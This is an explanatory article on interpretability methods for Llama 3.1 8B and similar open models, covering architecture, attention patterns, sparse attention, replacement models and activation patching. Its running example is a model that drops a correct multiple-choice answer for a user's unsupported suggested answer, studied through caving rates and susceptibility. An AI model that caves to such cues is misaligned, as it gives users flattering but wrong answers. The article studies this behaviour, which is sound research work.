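# Tracking circuits and attention in Llama 3.1 8B and similar open models to explain changes in behaviour

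## Llama 3.1 8B and what can be measured inside it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. Researchers often look for circuits, which are small sets of a model's components and connections that account for its behaviour on a specific task, such as answering multiple-choice questions. Once they have found a circuit, they can check whether it changed when the behaviour changed. This requires seeing and altering the model's internal values, so they use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect and modify. They often study Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024.

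A model asked which planet has the greatest mass, (A) Saturn, (B) Neptune, (C) Jupiter or (D) Earth, may correctly answer C but switch to B once the user adds "I think the answer is B." *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) defines a cue as added text that points to one option without giving real evidence for it, and caving as the switch to the cued wrong option. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, so the switch arises in the computation between the prompt and the answer. In an open-weight model, researchers can examine every step of that computation.

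### From a token to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a score for every token that could come next. Llama 3.1 8B does this with a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the description of transformers that circuit research commonly uses. The dimensions below come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024).

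The last token of the planet question comes just before the answer letter. The model first looks this token up in its embedding table, which holds a list of 4,096 numbers for each of about 128,000 tokens. The token's list is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every later layer adds its output.

The vector then passes through 32 layers, each with two parts. The first part is an attention layer, which has 32 attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from earlier positions to the current one, in proportions that make up its attention pattern. In the cued prompt, a head at the last position can bring in information from the letter B in the user's sentence. The embedding table, the feed-forward blocks and the final scoring step treat each position separately, so the cue can influence the answer only through attention heads. This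 is one reason why studies of how a prompt sways a model focus so much on attention.

The feed-forward block, or MLP, comes next. It takes the vector at one position, expands it into 14,336 values, and projects these back down to 4,096 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream. Written out, with x for the rescaled input vector and G, U and D for three matrices of trained weights, the block computes

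m = D ( SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux )

where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Each of the 14,336 products inside the brackets is the activation of one MLP neuron.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the logit for "C" is the highest, the model answers C.

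Because every component only adds to the residual stream, the vector that reaches the output step is a plain sum:

x₃₂ = x₀ + Σₗ ( Σₕ aₗₕ + mₗ )

Here x₀ is the embedding, aₗₕ is the output of head h in layer l, and mₗ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block. The sum has 1 + 1,024 + 32 = 1,057 terms. The model rescales the vector just before computing the scores, but the scaling factor is a known number for any given prompt. A researcher can therefore split the logit of B minus the logit of C exactly into 1,057 contributions. This split measures only direct effects. A head in layer 13 may contribute almost nothing directly and still matter a great deal, because its output changes the input to a head in layer 17. Finding such indirect effects requires experiments.

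Elhage and colleagues also point out that a transformer has far more components adding to the residual stream than the stream has dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has 112 neurons for each of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, before counting the attention heads. Different pieces of information must therefore share the same dimensions, and a person usually can't interpret a single coordinate of the vector on its own.

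The larger Llama 3.1 models use the same design, scaled up. The totals in this table are the Llama Team's per-layer figures multiplied by the number of layers.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 80 | 126 |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Attention heads per layer | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Attention heads in all | 1,024 | 5,120 | 16,128 |
| Key-value groups per layer | 8 | 8 | 8 |
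| MLP neurons per layer | 14,336 | 28,672 | 53,248 |
| MLP neurons in all | 458,752 | 2,293,760 | 6,709,248 |

The row for key-value groups reflects weight sharing between heads, which saves memory. Each head derives three kinds of vector from the residual stream, called queries, keys and values. In the 8B model, each group of four heads shares the weights for keys and values. A researcher can therefore swap the query weights of one head alone, but swapping its key weights also changes the other three heads in its group.

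A configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) adds that each head works with vectors of 128 numbers, that the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and that the model keeps separate token tables for input and output. These figures bring the parameter count to 8.03 billion, with about 5.6 billion in the feed-forward blocks, 1.3 billion in the attention heads and 1.05 billion in the two token tables. The heads move all the information that passes between positions but hold only a sixth of the parameters.

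### What open weights permit

Anyone who has the weights can record every quantity named so far. On a prompt of 200 tokens, the attention patterns alone come to about 20 million numbers. Researchers can also stop the computation partway, replace a value the model computed, and let the remaining layers run on. They can also train the model further on data of their choosing and compare the weights before and after. Free software automates most of the work of recording and replacing internal values. Gupta and colleagues, for example, used TransformerLens, an open-source library that does this for transformers.

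Someone who can use a model only through a company's API, the interface through which programs send it requests, sees just the text it returns and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens. They can count how often a cue changes the answer, but they cannot find out which heads were involved or test a guess about them. They also cannot be sure that the weights stay the same from one month to the next, which makes a change in behaviour harder to explain.

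### Why a model from 2024 is still in use

Llama 3.1 8B was far behind the leading models even when it was released, and the gap has grown a great deal since. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the Llama Team report 32.8% for the model's assistant version and list Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, at 59.4%. Guessing would give 25%.

Llama 3.1 8B suits this work because it is small. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B Files* lists four weight files that total about 15 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, the type of graphics processor on which Meta trained the 405B model, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the whole model fits on one with ample room for recorded values. The small size matters because causal experiments need many runs. Replacing the output of every head, one at a time, on 100 questions takes 102,400 passes through the 8B model. The same experiment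 on the 405B model takes about 1.6 million passes, each needing about 50 times as much computation, for a total of roughly 800 times as much.

The largest open-weight models now have about a trillion parameters, around 125 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B. At 16 bits per parameter, their weights would take up 2,000 gigabytes, the memory of 25 H100s, and recording activations would take more. The difference in computation is smaller than this ratio suggests, because models of that size usually use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, whereas Meta chose a dense design for Llama 3.1 8B, which uses all the layers' weights for every token. In this field, "small" means small compared with those models, and eight billion parameters is still far more than anyone can examine one by one.

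Earlier users of Llama 3.1 8B have also published dictionaries of its features, which are recurring patterns of activation that researchers can try to label. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability data, offers dictionaries from OpenMOSS and EleutherAI on its *Llama3.1-8B* page. Its *fall update* lists another set for the assistant version, covering seven of the model's 32 layers. This advantage is shrinking, since Neuronpedia now also lists dictionaries for newer open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. The stronger reason to stay with Llama 3.1 8B, at least for studying change, is that so many models are derived from it.

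### One base model and its descendants

Meta trained the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token on a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. This produced a base model, which continues text. If it is given the planet question in plain form, it may answer or it may write another quiz question. Post-training then turned the base model into an assistant. The Llama Team used several rounds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts with good responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of responses to the same prompt so that the preferred one becomes more likely relative to the other.

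Meta released the base model and the finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but no checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the stages between, so researchers who find a difference between the two cannot tell which stage produced it. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built a different assistant by applying their own post-training to the same Llama 3.1 8B base, and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every stage. By their count, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena had publicly released post-training data in November 2024.

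Their recipe begins with SFT on about 939,000 prompts and continues with DPO. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or instructions to write exactly three paragraphs, and it receives a reward only when the check succeeds. Lambert and colleagues tested each 8B checkpoint on the same benchmarks, and ran Meta's assistant on them too:

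| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following precise instructions (IFEval) | Safety (average of six tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 76.2 | 72.8 | 93.1 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 84.3 | 81.1 | 87.2 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 87.6 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.4 | 80.6 | 75.2 |

The mathematics score improved at every stage while the safety score fell. Most of both changes came at the DPO stage, which a comparison of only the first and last rows would not show.

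Other descendants of the same base include Hermes 3 8B, from the company Nous Research, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training the base on the written reasoning of a much larger model. Their common ancestry helps anyone tracking a circuit. Head 7 of layer 15 in Tülu 3 and head 7 of layer 15 in Meta's assistant began with the same weights, so it makes sense to ask what each training recipe did to that head. Head numbers don't correspond between models that were pretrained separately, and Gupta and colleagues found that the heads behind caving had different positions in each model family they examined.

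Comparing two successive Tülu 3 checkpoints, which differ by one training stage, is a much better way to study what a kind of training does than comparing Meta's assistant with Tülu 3. Meta's assistant and Tülu 3 differ in data, methods and number of training rounds at once.

### What counts as a change in behaviour

In this field, a change in behaviour is a measured difference in a model's outputs on inputs the researcher chose beforehand. An impression that a model has become more agreeable does not count without a chosen set of questions and a measure of agreeableness.

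For the planet question the simplest measure is whether the answer switches. Gupta and colleagues define the caving rate as the share of switches to the cued option among the questions that the model answers correctly without the cue. Their finer measure, susceptibility, is the rise in the probability of the cued option:

Δp(B) = p(B with the cue) − p(B without the cue)

Suppose the cue raises the probability of B from 0.05 to 0.40 while C stays ahead at 0.50. The model still answers C, but its susceptibility on this question is 0.35. A study that counted only switched answers would miss this effect.

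Even with clear definitions, the measurement can go wrong. Gupta and colleagues took each model's answer from the scores of the option letters instead of letting the model write a reply. The two methods agreed on 94% to 100% of prompts for five assistant models, but on only 60% to 93% for base models given plain text. They also found that data preparation had left the cued and uncued prompts identical in 24% of their suggested-answer items, and they excluded those items from the caving and susceptibility figures. Including them would have made every model look more resistant than it was.

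A model's output can change because the prompt changed, the weights changed, or someone directly edited the values computed inside the model. These causes need different explanations, but they are easy to confuse when all three produce the same switch from C to B.

When the user adds "I think the answer is B", the model's weights stay the same, so explaining a change in its behaviour means showing how the added tokens altered the computation. The runs with and without this sentence do not line up token by token because one prompt is longer, so researchers usually compare them at the last position, where the answer begins.

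To study changed weights, researchers can give the same cued prompt to the DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Tülu 3. Any difference in the answer must then come from the last stage of training. The positions match exactly, but any of the 8 billion parameters may have changed. Comparing a base model with its assistant version also requires care in choosing a prompt that is fair to both. Assistant models are designed for a chat template, a fixed layout with markers for who is speaking, but four of the six base models that Gupta and colleagues tested hardly ever answered correctly in that layout. A base model that gets the planet question wrong from the start has no correct answer to give up, and this alone can make it look sturdier than its assistant version in chat format.

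A direct edit changes a model's internal activations while leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. A researcher runs the cued question, replaces one head's output at the last position with its output on the uncued question, and checks whether the answer returns from B to C. Users don't make such edits, but the edits help explain changes that occur in practice. If restoring the uncued outputs of a few heads undoes the switch, the cue was acting at least partly through those heads. The same reasoning applies to changes across training. Gupta and colleagues ran one Tülu 3 checkpoint with attention patterns taken from the next to see how much of the difference between the two checkpoints those patterns accounted for.

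## What an attention pattern shows and what it does not

Researchers who want to find out how the sentence "I think the answer is B" sways a model often begin by checking which attention heads give it weight. The weights are easy to record and draw as a heat map, but also easy to misread, because a weight is only one part of what a head contributes.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Take one head, and let xⱼ be the rescaled residual vector at position j. The head multiplies this vector by three matrices of trained weights, Q, K and V, to get a query, a key and a value, each with 128 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B:

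qⱼ = Q xⱼ,  kⱼ = K xⱼ,  vⱼ = V xⱼ

To compute its output at position i, the head compares the query there with the key at every position j up to and including i. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √128

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Llama also rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so a score reflects distance as well as content. The weights Aᵢⱼ for a given i are the attention pattern at that position. The head adds up the values in these proportions, and a fourth matrix, O, turns the result back into 4,096 numbers:

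aᵢ = O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (OV xⱼ)

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head does two separable jobs. Q and K determine which positions the head attends to. O and V determine what it adds to the residual stream from those positions, and they can change the information as well as move it. If the head gave position j all its weight, it would add the vector OV xⱼ. When the attention pattern is held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads.

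Softmax weights sum to 1, so a head's weight on a token can fall even when the query matches that token as well as before. Suppose a head gives option C a weight of 0.5 on the plain planet question, and the user's sentence then adds a token with the same score as C. If no other score changes, the weight on C falls to 0.33.

The four heads in each of Llama's groups share K and V weights but have their own Q and O weights, so they use the same key and value at any given position. They can still attend to different positions because their queries differ, and they can write the same value into the residual stream in different directions. If V discards some fact about a token, none of the four can copy it from that position. A change to V during fine-tuning alters what all four copy, even if the change was useful in only one of them. If a cue changes the key at some position, all four heads may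 shift their attention together, so their shifts shouldn't count as four independent pieces of evidence that the position matters.

### Head types and the tests behind them

Researchers name heads after what they do on a chosen kind of text. Three types come up often.

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "Potter" and raises the logit for "Potter". This takes two layers, because a head in an earlier layer must first record at each position which token came before it. The induction head's query for "Harry" then matches the key that holds "the previous token was Harry". Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. To test for an induction head, researchers usually repeat a string of random tokens, so that the model can't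 rely on its knowledge of language. At each token in the second copy, they measure the head's weight on the token that followed the same item in the first copy. A high average identifies the attention pattern. To establish the head's function, they also check that it raises the logit of the token it attends to and that removing it makes the model worse at copying.

A retrieval head fetches a detail from far back in a long text. To find such heads, researchers hide a sentence in unrelated material and ask the model a question that only this sentence answers. As the model writes its reply, they count how often each head's largest attention weight falls on the hidden sentence's copy of the token the model is about to write. Heads with a high count across many texts and hiding places are classed as retrieval heads.

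The third type concentrates its attention on the first token, which is usually a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink and identify it by a high average weight on that token across unrelated texts. The common explanation is that a head's weights must sum to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is available from every position, and a head can learn to copy almost nothing from it. Measuring the size of the copied vector shows whether a given head does copy so little.

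These labels describe behaviour on the test's inputs, and a head may do other things elsewhere. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, give the example of successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but some of which also handle acronyms, copying and comparisons of size. They also cite an inspection of every head in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, in which attempts at interpretation failed for more than 90% of heads, so the named types cover only a minority.

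### From attention to influence

Suppose a head at the last position of the cued planet question gives most of its weight to the letter B in the user's sentence. It is tempting to conclude that the user's B is driving the answer. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The vector at that position holds information about the user's B.
2. A large weight means a large share of what the head copies.
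3. What the head copies moves the answer towards B.
4. The attention helped to produce the answer and did not merely follow from it.

The vector at a position represents that token alone only at the input to the first layer. By layer 20, nineteen attention layers may have added information from earlier tokens. The position of the letter B may hold information about the whole sentence, such as the user's confidence, and the full stop after it may hold the suggested answer. A head that attends only to the full stop could therefore pass on the suggested answer even though the heat map shows no weight on B.

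A token can receive most of a head's attention and still contribute little to its output. Suppose a head gives weight 0.9 to a token whose copied vector has length 0.05, and weight 0.1 to another whose copied vector has length 2. The contributions have lengths 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the token with a tenth of the attention contributes more than four times as much as the other. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the token with 90% of the attention accounts for about 5% of the squared length of the head's output.

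*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens with low attention weights in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors. In BERT, a Google model from 2018 that predicts masked words, heads often give very large weights to the tokens that separate sentences, yet changing those weights does not affect the model's predictions. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) attributes this to those tokens having short value vectors. In Llama, the four heads of a group share a value vector but have different output matrices, so a researcher has to measure the vector's length after multiplying it by the head's output matrix O.

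Accounting for length is not enough either, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel and leave little trace in the output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore proposes a measure based on projection, which accounts for alignment (the angle between the vectors in the sum) as well as the vectors' weights and lengths.

Even a large contribution may have no bearing on the choice between B and C. If u_B and u_C are the rows of the output matrix for the two letters, and r is the final rescaling factor, position j contributes this much to the logit of B minus the logit of C through the head's direct path:

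Aᵢⱼ (u_B − u_C) · (OV xⱼ) / r

When the copied vector is perpendicular to u_B − u_C, the head has no direct effect on the difference between the B and C logits, however long the vector is. The head may still matter indirectly, through later heads. Other heads may also cancel its effect, or supply the same information if a researcher removes the head. Researchers can't tell which of these happens from attention patterns alone and need an experiment, such as replacing the pattern with one from the uncued run.

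Attention to an answer may also result from the model's preference for it. A head in layer 25 computes its query from a residual vector to which 24 layers have already added their output. If those layers have already given B the lead, the query may match the key at the letter B because of that lead. The heat map would look the same if the head had brought in the cue. The problem is more obvious when a model writes "B" and then justifies it. Tokens in the justification may attend heavily to B because it is now part of the text, and this attention cannot have caused the choice of B. When the model answers with a single letter, a researcher can test for the problem by replacing the last position's residual vector, just before the head, with the one from a run in which the model favours C. If the head's attention moves from B to C, it depends on what the earlier layers computed at that position.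 If removing the head also leaves the answer at B, the head probably did not determine the answer.

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) sums up two objections that Jain and Wallace raised in 2019 to using attention weights as explanations. The weights agree poorly with other measures of a token's importance, and several different explanations can lead to the same output. The paper also proves that the attention tokens receive cannot be their Shapley values if some tokens receive more than others. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a payoff among players according to what each adds, averaged over all the orders in which they could join. They must add up to the total payoff, so for attention weights the payoff would have to be the sum of all the weights. But a token that attends to others adds exactly 1 to that sum however much attention it receives, because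 its own weights sum to 1.

The proof rules out reading attention weights as fair shares of credit, but many people who use heat maps never read them that way. The more serious objection in practice is that a head's output depends on the vectors it copies as well as the weights, so a bright square does not necessarily mean a strong influence. The weights can still help narrow a search. If a weight multiplied by its copied vector is close to zero, the head is carrying almost nothing from that position on that prompt, and a researcher can rule out that route. Comparisons before and after fine-tuning need the same care, because a head can keep its attention pattern but copy something quite different.

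### Training a model to use fewer connections

Another approach is to change the model so that its attention is easier to read. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further until almost all their attention weights were exactly zero. They gave each pair of positions a gate that is open with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A closed gate sets that pair's attention weight to zero after the softmax.

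Training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the model's prediction loss. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. The pressure to close gates rises while the loss is below the limit and falls when the loss goes above it. Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, an open model close in size to Llama 3.1 8B:

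| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Loss before sparse training | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit on loss during sparse training | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Training time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of the limit. A 0.02 rise in loss means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 2%, and a 0.04 rise means it falls by about 4%. OLMo-7B largely kept its scores on a set of benchmarks. In a preliminary experiment, the smaller Llama 3.2 1B also showed little drop in performance on long texts. On a test of finding a fact hidden in a long document, the sparse version scored 0.919 and the ordinary one 0.918.

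To see whether the sparse models were easier to explain, Draye and colleagues gave ordinary and sparse versions of GPT-2 a string of letters, then the same string without its last letter, which the model had to supply. They replaced each head's output with its output on an altered prompt and ranked the heads by how much this changed the right letter's lead over a wrong one. They then kept only the top heads active and counted how many were needed to preserve 90% of the lead. Ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads, and the sparse version needed 9. Those 9 also showed much cleaner induction patterns, in which each token attends to a single earlier position.

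That comparison uses only one prompt and is more favourable than most of their results. On the other tasks, which included completing a sentence with the right person's name and continuing a year with a later one, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer individual connections between positions.

The sparse GPT-2 also lost most of its attention sinks. The share of attention on the first token stays high through the later layers of the ordinary model, but in the sparse one it drops sharply after the first three layers and is about zero from layer 5 onward. This fits the usual explanation of sinks, because gated weights no longer have to sum to 1 and a head can output nothing.

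When a gate is closed, the head copies exactly nothing from that position, which a small weight in an ordinary model doesn't guarantee, but when it is open, the length and direction of the copied vector still have to be measured. The larger drawback is that the sparse model is a different model from the original. On two tasks, the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 overlapped with those in the original by only 40% to 50%. Individual connections overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% when heads were matched at random. Draye and colleagues accept this because they set out to reorganise the computation, not to preserve it. But if the aim is to explain why Llama 3.1 8B stopped giving its correct answer, a circuit found in a sparse version is a hypothesis that still needs testing in the original. Comparing two checkpoints this way would mean sparsifying both, and the extra training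 could itself create differences between them.

### Replacing attention with simpler units

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trains a more readable substitute for each attention layer, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), without changing the model's weights. Lorsa takes the same input as the original layer, and training minimises the squared difference between the two outputs. It replaces Llama 3.1 8B's 32 heads per layer with about 32,000 small units, of which only the 128 with the largest activations contribute at any token.

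Each unit writes along a single direction, so its value at each position is one number. Its activation at position i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

and every term in the sum is the amount that one earlier token contributes. He and colleagues display these products, which they call the z pattern, instead of the attention weights. In the worked example above, a z pattern would show 0.045 and 0.2 where a heat map shows 0.9 and 0.1. The problem of alignment shrinks to whether a number is positive or negative.

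He and colleagues use so many units because heads may not be the right pieces to interpret. They argue that one head can mix several functions and one function can extend across several heads, which they call attention superposition. About a quarter of the units they learned drew on more than one original head. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, a unit that predicts a repeated "you" drew almost equally on two heads in the same layer, so reading either head's pattern alone would miss about half of the mechanism.

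They also found units for arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B. On the prompt "36+62=", three units bring the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Three other units do the same for 62. This account is far more specific than "the head attends to the first number", but it describes the substitute, so its worth depends on how well the substitute matches the original.

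Lorsa leaves part of each layer's output unexplained. He and colleagues found that its errors correlate with those of sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into features from a learned dictionary, so the two methods may be missing some of the same structure. Lorsa's units are also not fully independent. Groups of 128 share the same Q and K because accuracy dropped when the team gave the units smaller queries and keys. Llama's substitute layers have eight times as many parameters as the originals by the team's count, and most of the units are inactive. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* page attributes the inactive features in attention layers mainly to the low-rank structure of those layers' outputs, which vary much more along some directions than others. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes a remedy that initialises each batch of units in the directions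 that one original head uses.

In February 2026, OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders, which are sparse, more readable substitutes for the feed-forward blocks, to form what it calls complete replacement models. These fill a gap in attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the ordinary procedure, which replaces the feed-forward blocks with transcoders but treats the attention patterns as constants. The resulting graph can show that information moved from one position to another, but it does not explain why a head attended where it did.

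A complete replacement model adds the attention units to the graph. For each unit, it lists the pairs of query-position and key-position features that contributed most to the unit's attention from the query position to the key position. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced in April that Neuronpedia could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a model about a fifth the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

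For the cued planet question, this kind of graph could help distinguish a head that brings in the user's suggestion from one that follows a choice already made. Features for the suggestion on the key side would favour the first explanation, while features for "the answer is B" on the query side would favour the second. The graph is more trustworthy the more closely the replacement reproduces the original model. Neither the announcement nor Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* page gives a figure for this on Qwen3-1.7B, so anyone using the graphs needs to check their main claims by intervening on the original model.

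## Testing whether a component causes a behaviour

Researchers typically use activation patching to test whether a head that attends to the user's answer affects the model's answer. They copy an internal value from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes.

### One replacement, one measurement

Patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. For the planet question, the user's sentence could read "I think the answer is C" in the original prompt and "I think the answer is B" in the altered one. Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The procedure, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it, goes as follows:

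1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the altered prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as one head's output at the last position, with the saved value. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Compare the new output with the output from step 2.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every head shows which heads matter for this pair of prompts. In large models, researchers often estimate the effects with gradients instead of running every replacement.

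To compare effects across prompts, researchers usually divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Suppose the logit of C minus the logit of B is 3 in the original run and −1 in the altered run. Patching the head raises the difference to 1 in the altered run. The recovery is (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 0.5, so restoring this one head reverses half of the altered letter's effect on the logit difference. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original difference. Values outside this range also occur.

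The recovery from patching several components together doesn't necessarily equal the sum of their separate recoveries. When Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the blocks' separate effects.

The formula also misleads when the two prompts produce nearly the same logit difference. If the gap between them is 0.05, a patch that moves the logit difference by 0.04 scores 0.8. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, therefore checked their results on Llama 3.1 8B and three other models after dropping runs with a gap below 0.10. Their prompts were short Python programs whose comments or names either matched the code or contradicted it. When a misleading cue replaced a correct one, Llama's accuracy in predicting a program's output fell from 84.4% to 64.4%.

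They patched the residual stream one layer and position at a time. Across the four models, the median best recovery was 1.01 at the changed words, typically around layer 2, and 1.00 at the last position, around layers 23 to 26. Both figures mostly follow from the design, because patching the changed words early on is nearly the same as changing the prompt, and patching the last position near the end nearly replaces the output. The results around layers 10 and 11 are more informative. There, a few other tokens passed a threshold of 0.3, and the median recovery among only those tokens was 0.52. Half of the runs had at most one such token.

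### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Copying an original value into the altered run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer without any other intervention. Researchers can also copy an altered value into the original run to test whether the original value is necessary, since the answer should break if the model needed it. Many papers call the first method denoising and the second noising.

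*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a small logical example to show that the two tests can disagree. In the example, components X and Y both feed into Z, which produces the answer.

| Z needs | Restoring only X in the altered run | Corrupting only X in the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Both X and Y | No effect, because Y is still wrong | The answer breaks |
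| Either X or Y | The answer returns | No effect, because Y is still right |

When components X and Y both feed into component Z, a study that only restores values will miss X if Z needs both inputs, and a study that only corrupts values will miss X if either input is enough. Transformers contain both arrangements, so both tests are worth running.

Sufficiency is also a weaker finding than it sounds. In the original run, a head in layer 25 receives correct inputs from 24 earlier layers, so copying its output also copies the effects of their computation. Restoring that output may bring back C even if the heads that picked up the user's letter are in layer 13.

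### What to put in place of a removed component

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with another value. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, which keeps the constant part of the output and removes the part that varies. Resampled ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, often one drawn at random. The model really produces that value, but it brings in information about the other prompt, so a researcher has to average over many draws.

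Zero is the hardest of these values to justify, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. If a neuron's value normally lies between 3 and 5, the later layers never received a zero from it in training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, uses zero ablation only when there is no contrasting pair of prompts.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the problem precise by putting all three methods on one scale. Take a neuron whose value is 5 on a true statement and 3 on a matching false one. The midpoint m = 4 carries no information about which statement the model has read. If a is the neuron's normal value on the current prompt, then writing a value v gives a dose of

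λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the opposite false statement, the midpoint is 4, and the dose of an intervention is (new activation − 4) / (original activation − 4). A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the signal, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the opposite statement. On the true statement, zero ablation gives a dose of (0 − 4) / (5 − 4) = −4, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. On the false statement, the dose is (0 − 4) / (3 − 4) = 4, which strengthens the signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average over a balanced set of prompts, but the dose can be far from 0 for an individual pair.

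Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching with a carefully chosen second prompt. Ablating a head that recognises multiple-choice questions would disrupt the planet question, although the head has nothing to do with the user's suggestion. Patching between the two versions of the suggestion leaves that head's output much the same, because both prompts are multiple-choice questions.

### Following a single connection

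Replacing a head's output changes the input to every later component, so an effect on the answer does not reveal the route it took. Path patching sends the replacement to one receiving component only. Because the residual stream is a sum, the receiver's input changes by the difference between the sender's two outputs:

x′ = x + (a_altered − a_original)

All other terms, including the outputs of components between the sender and receiver, keep their values from the original run. The researcher computes the receiver's output from x′, inserts it into the original run and recomputes the later layers. If the receiver is the final scoring step, the result is the sender's direct effect on the answer.

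Suppose ordinary patching shows that a head in layer 13 and a head in layer 17 both matter. The layer-17 head may pass on information from the layer-13 head, or the layer-13 head may act on the output directly while the layer-17 head strengthens or weakens its signal. Patching the direct path from the layer-13 head to the output has an effect only in the second case.

When the receiver is another head, a researcher can patch its query, key and value inputs separately to find out whether the sender affects where the receiver attends or what it copies. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream, then testing individual components, and testing paths last. This narrows the search in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers.

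### Intervening on attention itself

Replacing a head's whole output mixes the effect of where it attends with the effect of what it copies. Researchers can separate the two by changing the attention weights and keeping the value vectors fixed.

To block an attention connection between two tokens, researchers set its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens. Blocking the first changes the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4, because they must still sum to 1. The head now copies more from the other two tokens, which may also affect the answer. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids this side effect by leaving the other weights at 0.3 and 0.2, but the total is then 0.5, whereas in normal use it is always 1.

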